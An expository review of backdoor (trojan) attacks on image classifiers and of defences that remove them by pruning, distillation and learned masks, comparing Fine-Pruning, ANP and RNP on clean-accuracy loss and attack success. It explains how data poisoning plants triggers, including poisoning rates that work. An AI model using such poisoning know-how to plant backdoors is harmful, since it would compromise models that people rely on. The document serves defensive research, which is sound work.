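# Removing Trojans from Neural Networks by Pruning, Distillation and Other Compression, and the Cost to Accuracy on Clean Data

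## Backdoors, compression and the accuracy at stake

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as expected. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might label signs correctly for months, then label a stop sign as a speed limit sign because someone has stuck a yellow square on it.

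Researchers call the removal of such a behaviour from an already trained network cleansing (some papers say mitigation, purification or repair). In one large family of cleansing methods, the defender removes part of the network or its behaviour, for instance by deleting neurons or by training a second network to reproduce only part of what the first one does. Engineers developed these techniques, collectively called compression, to make networks smaller and reduce the computation they need. Removing a backdoor this way may also reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs it has not seen before. How large is that loss, and how much of it comes from compression rather than the retraining that usually goes with it?

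### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually implant a backdoor through data poisoning, in which they alter part of the training data and the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that this works on handwritten digits and traffic signs.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training (5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing. An attacker might choose "airplane" as the target class and a white square of 3×3 pixels in the bottom left corner as the trigger. Under the poisoning rule in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024), she selects each of the 45,000 training images in the other nine classes with a probability of 10%, adds the white square to each selected image and relabels it as an airplane. This changes about 4,500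 images. The airplane class then holds about 9,500 images, nearly half of them pictures of frogs, trucks and so on with a white square in the corner.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average error on the labels. In a doctored frog picture labeled "airplane", the square is the only feature that matches the label. The network therefore learns to associate the square with airplanes, while the far more numerous clean frog pictures keep it recognizing ordinary frogs. One network that Gu, Javidi and colleagues poisoned at this rate classified 88.95% of clean test images correctly and assigned 95.06% of triggered ones to the target class.

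An attacker can succeed by poisoning far less than ten per cent of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used only about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000, and their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Testing on clean images does not expose a backdoor. In one set of digit experiments, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found that the backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly below it.

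### What the defender has to work with

The defender typically receives a finished model from a contractor or a public repository. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. For their review, they assume the defender has the model's parameters and a small set of clean examples, but no triggered examples. She does not know what the trigger looks like or which class it leads to, and she may not know that there is a backdoor.

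It is standard to assume that the defender has some clean examples, according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. A common amount is 5% of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 means 2,500 images, or about 250 per class. These are far too few to train a comparable network from scratch, so the defender tries to repair the one she has.

The defender can measure accuracy on clean images at every step of the cleansing, but she cannot measure whether the backdoor still works because she does not know the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that she therefore cannot tell how much pruning is enough. She has to decide how far to go based only on the change in clean accuracy. Researchers can report both clean accuracy and the backdoor's success rate because they planted the backdoor themselves.

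### Why compression might remove a backdoor

Pruning means removing weights, neurons or whole channels from a network, or setting them to zero. (A channel is one feature map of a convolutional layer, and most pruning defences treat it as a neuron.) Liu and colleagues reason that if a network can learn a backdoor and still do its normal job, it had spare capacity. There is direct evidence that backdoors sometimes use this capacity. In the last convolutional layer of a poisoned traffic-sign network, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. A defender who deletes the neurons that stay inactive on clean images may therefore delete the backdoor too.

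Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs or internal features of another, the teacher. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) argues that this can remove a backdoor because the defender shows the teacher only clean images, so the teacher's response to the trigger never occurs and the student cannot copy it. The argument is most convincing when the student starts from fresh weights, because a student that starts as a copy of the suspect network already contains the backdoor, which training must then remove.

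Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number, rounding it to the nearest available value. Rounding could break a backdoor that depends on very fine differences between weights. This argument is weaker than the other two because rounding disturbs the weights behind the normal task just as much, and there is no obvious reason why a trigger response that works 95% of the time would be more fragile than performance on the normal task.

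Low-rank approximation replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. A 512×512 matrix holds 262,144 numbers, while a rank-64 approximation needs 65,536. The approximation keeps the directions along which the matrix acts most strongly and drops the weak ones. A backdoor might lie in those weak directions if clean inputs make little use of it. Layer merging, a related method, replaces two or more consecutive layers with one. The merger is exact when the layers are purely linear; otherwise it loses the contribution of the nonlinear step between them.

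Pruning and low-rank approximation both assume that the backdoor occupies parts of the network that contribute little on clean inputs. An attacker who controls training can violate this assumption by making the network use the same neurons for the backdoor and for clean inputs.

The word "compression" is also slightly misleading in this literature, because these defences often remove some of a network's function without making it smaller. Many pruning defences multiply channels by a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means pruned. The weight arrays keep their shape and take up as much memory as before, unless somebody rebuilds the network without the pruned channels. Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one, as Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) recount in *Neural Attention Distillation*. In their own defence, however, the student is the backdoored network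 itself, and the teacher is a copy of it that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, on the defender's clean data. If a student as large as its teacher loses accuracy, lack of capacity cannot be the reason.

### How researchers measure success and cost

Two numbers dominate the field. Write f for the network, x for a test image with true class y, T(x) for the same image with the trigger added, and t for the attacker's target class. In the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, lightly simplified:

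- clean accuracy = probability that f(x) = y
- attack success rate (ASR) = probability that f(T(x)) = t

Evaluators usually exclude images that already belong to the target class t from the attack success rate (ASR), because a network without a backdoor would also assign them to t. A defence's loss of accuracy is the clean accuracy before cleansing minus the clean accuracy after it. A low ASR after cleansing does not prove that the backdoor is gone. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies that found suppressed backdoors can return.

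Many of the comparisons between defences rely on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that runs attacks and defences under one protocol and publishes its code, trained models and a leaderboard. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an expanded version with 20 attacks, 32 defences and results for 11,492 pairings. These cover four model architectures, poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%, and four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same format with 100 classes), the German traffic-sign set GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

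Wu and colleagues also report a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

Suppose a defence cuts ASR from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 92% to 89%. Its DER is 0.935, compared with 0.95 if it had lost no accuracy. A user might well care about a three-point loss, but it barely changes the score because the drop in ASR is so much larger. Readers who want to know how much accuracy cleansing loses therefore need to check the accuracy column separately.

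Five attacks from the benchmark recur in the experiments on cleansing:

- BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the image, as in the example above.
- Blended, which goes back to Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint pattern into the whole image.
- WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly and smoothly, so that no foreign pattern is visible.
- Input-Aware, by Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image.
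- TrojanNN starts from a trained model, designs a trigger to suit particular neurons in it, and then reinforces the link with poisoned data.

BadNets and Blended need nothing beyond access to the training data. For the other three the attacker must control the training as well.

The evidence is narrower than the size of the benchmark suggests. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. ImageNet-1K, a much harder image collection, appeared in only about 20% of the papers.

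### What "generalisation" can mean

The claim examined here comes from the introduction to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*. Gu, Javidi and colleagues write that many existing methods depend on some form of model compression, which "may harm the model's generalization capabilities". They give this as a reason to look for a different approach, but offer no measurement to support it at that point. Their own method replaces the final layer with a fixed symmetric one and fine-tunes the rest. Their account of earlier work includes distillation as well as pruning, so the claim seems to cover methods that don't change the network's size.

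Generalisation usually means average accuracy on unseen test images from the same source as the training images. By this measure, most defences at first seem to do little harm. Wu and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against attack success rate (ASR) for one architecture at 5% poisoning, and found that most defended models were nearly as accurate as the undefended ones. A "large decline" was the exception. However, small declines are hard to see on such a plot, and an average can hide variation within the test set.

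A stricter test measures accuracy on each class, or on rare kinds of example within a class. In CIFAR-100, a single class makes up 1% of the test set. If cleansing lowers accuracy on that class by 25 points and changes nothing else, the average falls by 0.25 points, which a small gain elsewhere would cancel. Song and colleagues measure this as class-wise loss, the drop in clean accuracy on one class after cleansing. They note that recent defence papers still commonly report only overall accuracy.

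Generalisation can also mean accuracy under distribution shift, where inputs differ systematically from the training data, such as traffic signs seen in fog or through a different camera. A network might keep its average accuracy on the standard test set but lose accuracy on these inputs, because pruning could remove features that look redundant on familiar images but help on unfamiliar ones. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot show whether this happens.

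Some reported differences are too small to interpret, even in average accuracy. A test set is a sample, so an accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 92% accuracy on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 10,000), or about 0.27 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly half a point either way. Before-and-after comparisons are somewhat more precise because both models are tested on the same images, and only images that exactly one model classifies correctly affect the difference. If there are 300 such images, the standard error of the difference is about √300 / 10,000, or 0.17 points.

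The uncertainty is much larger for single classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the same 92% has a standard error of about 0.86 points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, and at 71% accuracy, which is typical of a normally trained network on that dataset, the standard error is about 4.5 points. These figures leave out the variation between cleansing runs. Cleansing the same model again with a different random seed, or a different handful of clean images, gives a somewhat different network, and measuring that difference requires repeated runs.

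## Fine-Pruning and the removal of neurons that clean inputs leave inactive

Fine-Pruning, which Liu and colleagues published in 2018, was one of the first defences to remove a backdoor by deleting neurons. It deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, because removing them should not reduce accuracy on those inputs.

### How the method works

The defender starts with the suspect network and a set of clean validation images. She then takes four steps:

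1. She runs the images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. She deletes the neuron with the lowest average and measures accuracy on the validation images.
3. She repeats this, from the least active neuron upwards, until accuracy has fallen past a limit that she set beforehand.
4. She fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data with a small learning rate.

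Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features sparsely, so pruning them changes the network's behaviour more. The method also takes little computation. Pruning only requires running the network, and fine-tuning AlexNet, an image network, took them less than an hour, compared with more than six days to train it from scratch.

Liu and colleagues saw roughly three phases as the pruning went on. It first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, which changed neither clean accuracy nor attack success. It then removed neurons that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and attack success fell while clean accuracy held steady. Finally, it reached neurons needed to classify clean inputs, and the pruning stopped when clean accuracy dropped.

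In this invented example, a layer has ten neurons. Each row describes the network after one more neuron is deleted, except that the first three deletions share a row.

| Neurons deleted | Clean activation of the latest one | Its activation with the trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 95.0% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 95.0% | 99% |
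| 5 | 0.02 | 2.40 | 95.0% | 71% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 3.10 | 94.9% | 12% |
| 7 | 0.04 | 1.90 | 94.9% | 1% |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 92.7% | 1% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 84.0% | 1% |

Without the trigger, the defender can measure only the clean activations and the clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is practically the same after deleting four neurons, when the backdoor is intact, as after deleting seven, when it is gone. If she cautiously stopped after deleting half the layer, the attack would still succeed 71% of the time.

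Suppose the defender allows a loss of four points in clean accuracy. She stays within that limit until the ninth deletion, which takes her well past it. If she puts the ninth neuron back, accuracy is 92.7%, a loss of 2.3 points before fine-tuning. Almost all of that loss came from the eighth deletion, which she made after the backdoor was already gone.

The stopping rule builds in a loss of accuracy, because the defender must keep pruning until accuracy falls. That fall is her only sign that she has got past the neurons that clean inputs leave inactive. She could set a tighter limit on the loss, but a chance fluctuation might then stop her too early, particularly if she has few images. With 250 validation images, a four-point limit amounts to ten more misclassified images, and a one-point limit to two or three.

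### The experiments of 2018

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three networks. DeepID recognised the faces of 1,283 people, and its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. A version of AlexNet, trained on 3,000 samples, recognised spoken digits, and its trigger was a noise pattern that made it output the next digit up. Faster-RCNN located US traffic signs and classified them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs, and its trigger was a Post-it note stuck on the sign.

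Any wrong answer counted as a success in the traffic-sign attack, which had no target class. Liu and colleagues defined the attack's success rate as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. A rate of 35% means that the network kept 65% of its usual accuracy when the note was present.

When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 4%, pruning alone cut attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors failed fairly suddenly, and only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer had been pruned. That layer had 256 channels in the speech network, so the range would correspond to about 174 to 210 channels.

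At that point, clean accuracy was still close to its original level, which is hard to reconcile with a common criticism of the method. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024), for example, says that pruning inevitably affects performance on clean inputs because the final convolutional layer is so important. "Inevitably" seems too strong, at least for these three networks. But a large network may have a lot of spare capacity when it only has to tell apart ten digits or three kinds of sign.

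Liu and colleagues showed that pruning alone fails when an attacker has made the backdoor and the normal task share neurons. They added fine-tuning partly to handle this case and partly to restore the accuracy lost in pruning. Clean images activate the shared neurons, so training on these images changes the neurons' weights.

Fine-tuning alone should not remove a backdoor that sits in neurons whose output is zero on every clean image. These neurons receive a gradient of zero, so fine-tuning does not change their weights. Pruning deletes these neurons first, so each step deals with a case that the other would miss.

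The table below gives the results for the ordinary backdoors and for those that share neurons with the normal task.

| Network and backdoor | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after Fine-Pruning | Attack success before | Attack success after fine-tuning only | Attack success after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
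| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 98.8% | 98.6% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 82.0% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Accuracy falls by at most 0.2 points. On the 1,684 speech test samples, that is three or four samples, well within the noise. The abstract by Liu and colleagues gives a slightly different best case, in which attack success falls to 0% "with only a 0.4% drop in accuracy". No single row matches this, but the 0.4% may be the difference between the 98.6% in the fourth row and the 99.0% that the ordinary speech network had before cleansing.

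The face network doesn't fit the argument about zero gradients. Fine-tuning alone completely removed its ordinary backdoor, although by that argument it should not have changed the backdoor's neurons. Perhaps clean faces activated those neurons slightly, or changes elsewhere in the network were enough to break the link between the trigger and the target.

The two traffic-sign networks became 2.4 and 5.4 points more accurate. Pruning alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because fine-tuning gives the networks extra training on clean data, and fine-tuning without pruning also raised accuracy on both. A before-and-after comparison therefore combines the damage from pruning with the benefit of more training, so a difference near zero could mean that both effects were small or that two large effects offset each other.

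According to *TARE* (2026), the reported loss of accuracy on clean inputs depends largely on how much clean data is available for the repair. Liu and colleagues considered a user who owns the training data and outsources only the training, so she may have far more clean data than the 5% that later tests usually allow.

### Do backdoors really use separate neurons?

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues later tested this assumption on networks with 14 different backdoors in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. To measure how much the two behaviours interfere with each other, they computed each network's average gradient on a batch of clean images and on a batch of triggered ones, then took the angle between them. A gradient gives the direction of weight change that alters a behaviour fastest. If the angle is 90 degrees, a small step along one gradient changes one behaviour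 and leaves the other alone. Zhang and colleagues treat about 70 degrees as close enough for a deep network, and they predicted that pruning would work best against backdoors with large angles.

On CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning brought attack success below 6% for ten of the 14 backdoors. The other four stayed above 60%. A selection shows how well the angle predicts the outcome:

| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Attack success after Fine-Pruning |
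|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 78.8° | 1.5% |
| Lira | invisible noise from a second network | 72.8° | 60.4% |
| SIG | faint stripes over the whole image | 72.2° | 79.1% |
| DFST | change of image style | 64.5° | 0.1% |
| Instagram | photo filter | 62.4° | 0.6% |
| Reflection | faint reflection blended in | 61.0° | 99.9% |
| Composite | combination of ordinary features | 43.0° | 91.3% |

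The top and bottom rows fit the prediction. Composite is the clearest case of sharing, since its trigger consists of features that the network also needs for clean images. The middle rows fit poorly. Lira and SIG have angles above 70 degrees but survive, while the two filter-like triggers have angles below 65 degrees but disappear.

Outcomes also change with the dataset. On the German traffic signs, Fine-Pruning cut Lira's attack success rate to 0.25% but left the Instagram backdoor's at 78% and DFST's at 65%. Zhang and colleagues use a second measure, the linearity of the backdoor's response, to explain some of the failures, but Lira also has the maximum score on that measure. The angle seems to be only a rough guide to whether pruning will work.

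Across the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points, with losses from 0.7 to 6.9 points. The four networks that kept their backdoors also lost between 0.7 and 2.2 points.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence of sharing in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*. They trained backdoored networks to increase their error, once on clean images and once on triggered ones, and measured how much each neuron's weights changed. The neurons whose weights changed most in one case also tended to be those whose weights changed most in the other. Many of the neurons behind the backdoor therefore also matter for clean images.

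Lin and colleagues then used these changes to decide what to delete. For four CIFAR-10 backdoors, they zeroed all the weights of the most-changed neurons until attack success was almost zero. Clean accuracy fell from 91–93% to 70–76%. When they zeroed only the most-changed 70% of the weights in the selected neurons, clean accuracy fell only to 81–83%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 5% of the data then brought these less damaged networks back to about 91% accuracy on clean data. It also revived the backdoors slightly, to success rates between 1.7% and 7.6%. Deletion did a great deal of harm at first, but retraining undid most of it, so the small final loss in accuracy is a poor measure of how much normal function the deletion had removed.

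### How much of the cost comes from pruning?

Lin and colleagues also ran Fine-Pruning itself, with BackdoorBench's recommended settings and 5% clean data. Average attack success across eight CIFAR-10 backdoors fell only from 97.3% to 54.7%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.3% to 91.8%, but only because the network with the SIG backdoor gained 4.6 points from a starting accuracy of 84.5%. The other seven networks lost an average of 0.1 points.

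The BadNets attack still succeeded 57% of the time in this test, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reduced its success rate to 1.5% on the same dataset with a similar network. In *TARE*, Fine-Pruning on the last convolutional layer did worse still, failing in all 32 cases under what the paper calls a realistic defender, because no amount of pruning brought attack success down to 5%. Results this far apart suggest that implementation details matter as much as the idea, so it would be a mistake to quote one figure as the accuracy cost of Fine-Pruning.

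The most useful comparison in Lin and colleagues' results is with fine-tuning alone, because it retrains the network without deleting anything. The figures are averages over all classes, and over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset and defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning alone | 92.1% | 34.8% |
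| CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning | 91.8% | 54.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, no defence | 56.2% | 99.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuning alone | 55.6% | 40.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Fine-Pruning | 52.1% | 65.1% |

On CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning and fine-tuning alone differ by only 0.3 points of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, whose many classes probably leave the network less spare capacity, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and fine-tuning alone lowered it by 0.6. This suggests that pruning accounts for about 3.5 of the 4.1 points, and the backdoors survived more often with pruning than without it. However, Lin and colleagues used the recommended settings for each defence, so possible differences in learning rate or length of training could explain some of the gap.

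## Adversarial Neuron Pruning and learned pruning masks

Fine-Pruning deletes neurons with low average activation on clean images, but low activation is only a rough guide to which neurons belong to the backdoor. A neuron with a low average may respond strongly to a few unusual images, and deleting it reduces accuracy on them. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) proposed a more precise signal, which would let the defender delete fewer neurons and keep more of the useful ones.

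### Activating a backdoor without its trigger

Wu and Wang perturbed the network rather than the images. They multiplied each neuron's weights by a number close to 1 and its bias by another, choosing these numbers within a fixed limit to maximize the error on clean images. They did this to three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with no backdoor, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor.

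At the same limit, the two backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. In most of those errors, the networks assigned images without a trigger to the attacker's target class.

Suppose, for example, that a backdoor neuron's weighted inputs add up to 2.0 on a typical clean image and that its bias is −2.1. The sum is −0.1, and the neuron outputs zero because the sum is negative. If the weights increase by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the sum becomes 2.8 − 1.26 = 1.54, and the neuron fires much as it would with the trigger present. The same change could activate a neuron that does nothing for any class, but this would probably do less harm because the neuron's output would not push the network towards a particular answer.

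Class imbalance does not seem to be the cause. BadNets poisoning had left the target class with 7,250 training images and every other class with 4,750, and a network trained on such unbalanced data might favour the large class when perturbed. Wu and Wang therefore trained a clean network on an equally unbalanced set, using extra images with correct labels. Its error rate under perturbation was almost the same as that of the ordinary clean network.

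### The objective and the algorithm

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) turns this observation into a search for a mask:

min over m of [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

- w and b are the network's weights and biases, which never change.
- m is the mask, with one entry between 0 and 1 for each neuron.
- δ and ξ are the perturbations to the weights and biases, with one entry of each per neuron.
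- ε is the perturbation budget: every entry of δ and ξ lies between −ε and ε.
- ⊙ means multiplying all of a neuron's weights, or its bias, by that neuron's entry.
- L is the average classification loss on the defender's clean images.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the ordinary clean loss.

The first term favours masks that keep the network accurate, and the second favours masks that keep it accurate under the worst perturbation within the budget. With ε = 0.4, a perturbation can scale the weights of an unmasked neuron (m = 1) by 0.6 to 1.4, but those of a fully masked neuron (m = 0) only by −0.4 to 0.4. Lowering a neuron's mask therefore limits how strongly a perturbation can make it fire. If the neuron is useful, lowering its mask also raises the first term, so low masks should end up on neurons that cause harm when perturbed and that the network doesn't otherwise need.

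The algorithm has six steps:

1. Set every entry of m to 1.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and random values of δ and ξ within the budget.
3. Move δ and ξ one step of size ε in the direction that increases the loss, and clip them back to the range −ε to ε.
4. Move m a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and clip it to the range 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, in the main experiments 2,000 times.
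6. Prune the neurons whose mask is no higher than a threshold, here 0.2, and restore the other masks to 1.

Some networks use batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs and can cancel out equal changes to the weights and biases. In these networks, Wu and Wang therefore perturb and mask the layer's own scale and shift parameters.

The surviving neurons keep their original weights, and no fine-tuning follows. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from pruning, so ANP isolates pruning's effect on accuracy better than Fine-Pruning does. ANP also needs little data because the defender adjusts only one number per neuron, which for ResNet-18 means 4,810 numbers instead of about 11 million weights.

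### Results with 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images

Wu and Wang trained their backdoored networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and gave the defender some or all of the rest. They used six backdoors: BadNets, Blended, SIG, two versions of Input-Aware, and a clean-label attack that adds the trigger only to images already in the target class. The figures below are averages over all six, with five runs each. They also tried fine-tuning at two learning rates, and the table uses the lower one.

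| Clean images | Defence | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 94.0% | – | 97.6% |
| 5,000 | Fine-tuning alone | 87.1% | 6.9 | 2.1% |
| 5,000 | Fine-Pruning | 86.7% | 7.2 | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | ANP | 93.5% | 0.5 | 1.9% |
| 500 | Fine-tuning alone | 90.5% | 3.5 | 12.4% |
| 500 | Fine-Pruning | 92.0% | 2.0 | 21.3% |
| 500 | ANP | 92.5% | 1.5 | 1.2% |
| 50 | Fine-tuning alone | 88.9% | 5.1 | 43.6% |
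| 50 | Fine-Pruning | 90.4% | 3.6 | 34.2% |
| 50 | ANP | 87.5% | 6.5 | 2.1% |

ANP reduced average attack success to about 2% or less with each amount of data, but the loss of clean accuracy grew from half a point with 5,000 images to 6.5 points with 50. Retraining cannot explain this increase, because the method used none, so a shortage of clean data can make pruning itself more damaging. With five images per class, the defender probably has too little evidence of which neurons are useful and prunes the wrong ones.

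With 5,000 images, fine-tuning alone lost almost as much accuracy as Fine-Pruning, so pruning can hardly account for the seven-point gap between Fine-Pruning and ANP. The gap is therefore weak evidence that ANP selects neurons better. Strangely, both fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning kept more accuracy with 500 images than with 5,000. Wu and Wang suggest that a network easily overfits a very small set and so keeps more of its original accuracy. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,500 images, accuracy rose slightly, so the choice of learning rate may explain much of the loss here.

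Even with 500 images, ANP sometimes lost more clean accuracy than Fine-Pruning. Against BadNets, the simplest of the attacks, ANP lost 3.5 points and Fine-Pruning lost 1.6, although ANP left attack success at 0.5%, compared with 5.3% for Fine-Pruning.

Wu and Wang provide better evidence that the signal matters by setting α to 1, which removes only the perturbation term. They pruned the neurons with the lowest masks first. Attack success on BadNets became low once they had pruned more than 5% of the neurons, with or without the perturbation term. Beyond that point, clean accuracy stayed fairly high with the term but fell sharply without it.

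### How much the settings matter

For BadNets with 500 images, any α from 0.1 to 0.6 kept clean accuracy at 90% or above and attack success below 4%. Lower values, which put less weight on the clean loss, reduced clean accuracy, and higher values failed to remove the backdoor.

Perturbation budgets from 0.2 to 0.7 worked reasonably well, with an attack success rate of 7.5% at 0.2. Larger budgets reduced accuracy because the optimisation settled on a poor mask. MobileNet-V2, a compact network, needed a budget of 0.2 because its mask did not converge at 0.4.

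Pruning thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all four architectures that Wu and Wang tried, but no single percentage of neurons to prune worked for all of them. Attack success on ResNet-18 became low only after they had pruned 5% of its neurons, while MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy when they pruned more than 5%.

The number of neurons pruned does not reliably predict the loss of accuracy on clean data. Against the Blended attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.4, ANP pruned 233 neurons and left accuracy at 93.4% and attack success at 0.5%. When Wu and Wang used ten gradient steps instead of one to find each perturbation, ANP pruned 296 neurons, yet accuracy was higher, at 94.3%, and the attack succeeded 31% of the time. They suggest that a strong perturbation makes many neurons sensitive, so sensitivity no longer identifies the ones that belong to the backdoor.

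The defender cannot measure attack success, so Wu and Wang recommend tuning these settings on a known attack such as BadNets and reusing them. An α of 0.2 chosen this way also worked against the Blended attack.

### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, find the backdoor's neurons by first damaging the network's normal performance and then partly restoring it. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) has three stages:

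1. Unlearning. The defender trains all the weights to increase the loss on her clean images, and stops when accuracy on them is no better than guessing (10% on CIFAR-10). Call the damaged weights θ̂.
2. Recovery. She freezes θ̂ and trains a mask m, with one entry per channel, to minimise L(m ⊙ θ̂) on the same images. She clips each entry to the range 0 to 1.
3. Pruning. She returns to the original network and deletes the channels whose mask entries fell below a threshold.

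The method identifies backdoor channels by how far their masks fall during recovery. Unlearning on clean images mostly damages the normal task and leaves the backdoor largely intact, so the damaged network tends to assign every image to the target class. Because the mask can weaken channels but not strengthen them, recovery has to weaken those that push clean images towards the wrong class, and many of these belong to the backdoor. Li and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, in which recovery reuses the backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features, and this lowers their masks.

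Both training stages are necessary. On a BadNets network, recovery without unlearning left attack success at 100%. Unlearning without recovery removed the backdoor but cut clean accuracy from 93.4% to 40.5%. With both stages, clean accuracy was 92.2% and attack success was 0.2%.

Li and colleagues tested RNP on ResNet-18 networks with 12 different CIFAR-10 backdoors, using 500 clean images. Average attack success fell from 96.3% to 5.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. In the same test, ANP left attack success at 14.3% and clean accuracy at 90.6%. RNP also deleted fewer neurons than ANP, an average of 76 compared with 110.

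The difference was largest for an attack called FC, which makes poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. ANP deleted 199 neurons and lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, but the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. RNP deleted 155 neurons, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and reduced attack success to 1.8%. This fits the idea that a better signal for choosing which neurons to prune spares useful ones.

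However, the stopping rule also keeps RNP's loss small. By default, Li and colleagues prune until accuracy has dropped by about two points. Their results for BadNets show how much depends on stopping in the right place:

| Mask threshold | Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 93.4% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 92.8% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
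| 0.75 | 75 | 91.2% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 86.9% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.7 cuts attack success by 81 points and accuracy by only 0.6. In a set of 500 images, 0.6 points is three images, which a defender would hardly notice. Going on to 0.8 to be safe would reduce accuracy by another 5.3 points. Researchers who know the attack success rate can choose 0.7, which makes the defence look better than it would in practice.

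RNP does much worse when the attacker poisons less data. The next table gives results for BadNets, again with 500 clean images for the defender.

| Poisoned training images | Accuracy before | After ANP | After RNP | After RNP and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 93.4% | 91.6% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| 2,500 | 92.6% | 78.8% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| 500 | 92.7% | 59.4% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| 250 | 92.4% | 14.4% | 56.3% | 77.3% |

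RNP removed the backdoor almost completely in every case, with attack success at or below 5.3%, but with 250 poisoned images it also greatly reduced accuracy on clean data. Li and colleagues suspect that a backdoor learned from few examples is more thoroughly mixed in with the useful neurons. Most of the main results in this literature come from attacks that poison 5% to 10% of the data, so they may understate how much clean accuracy is lost in removing a subtler backdoor.

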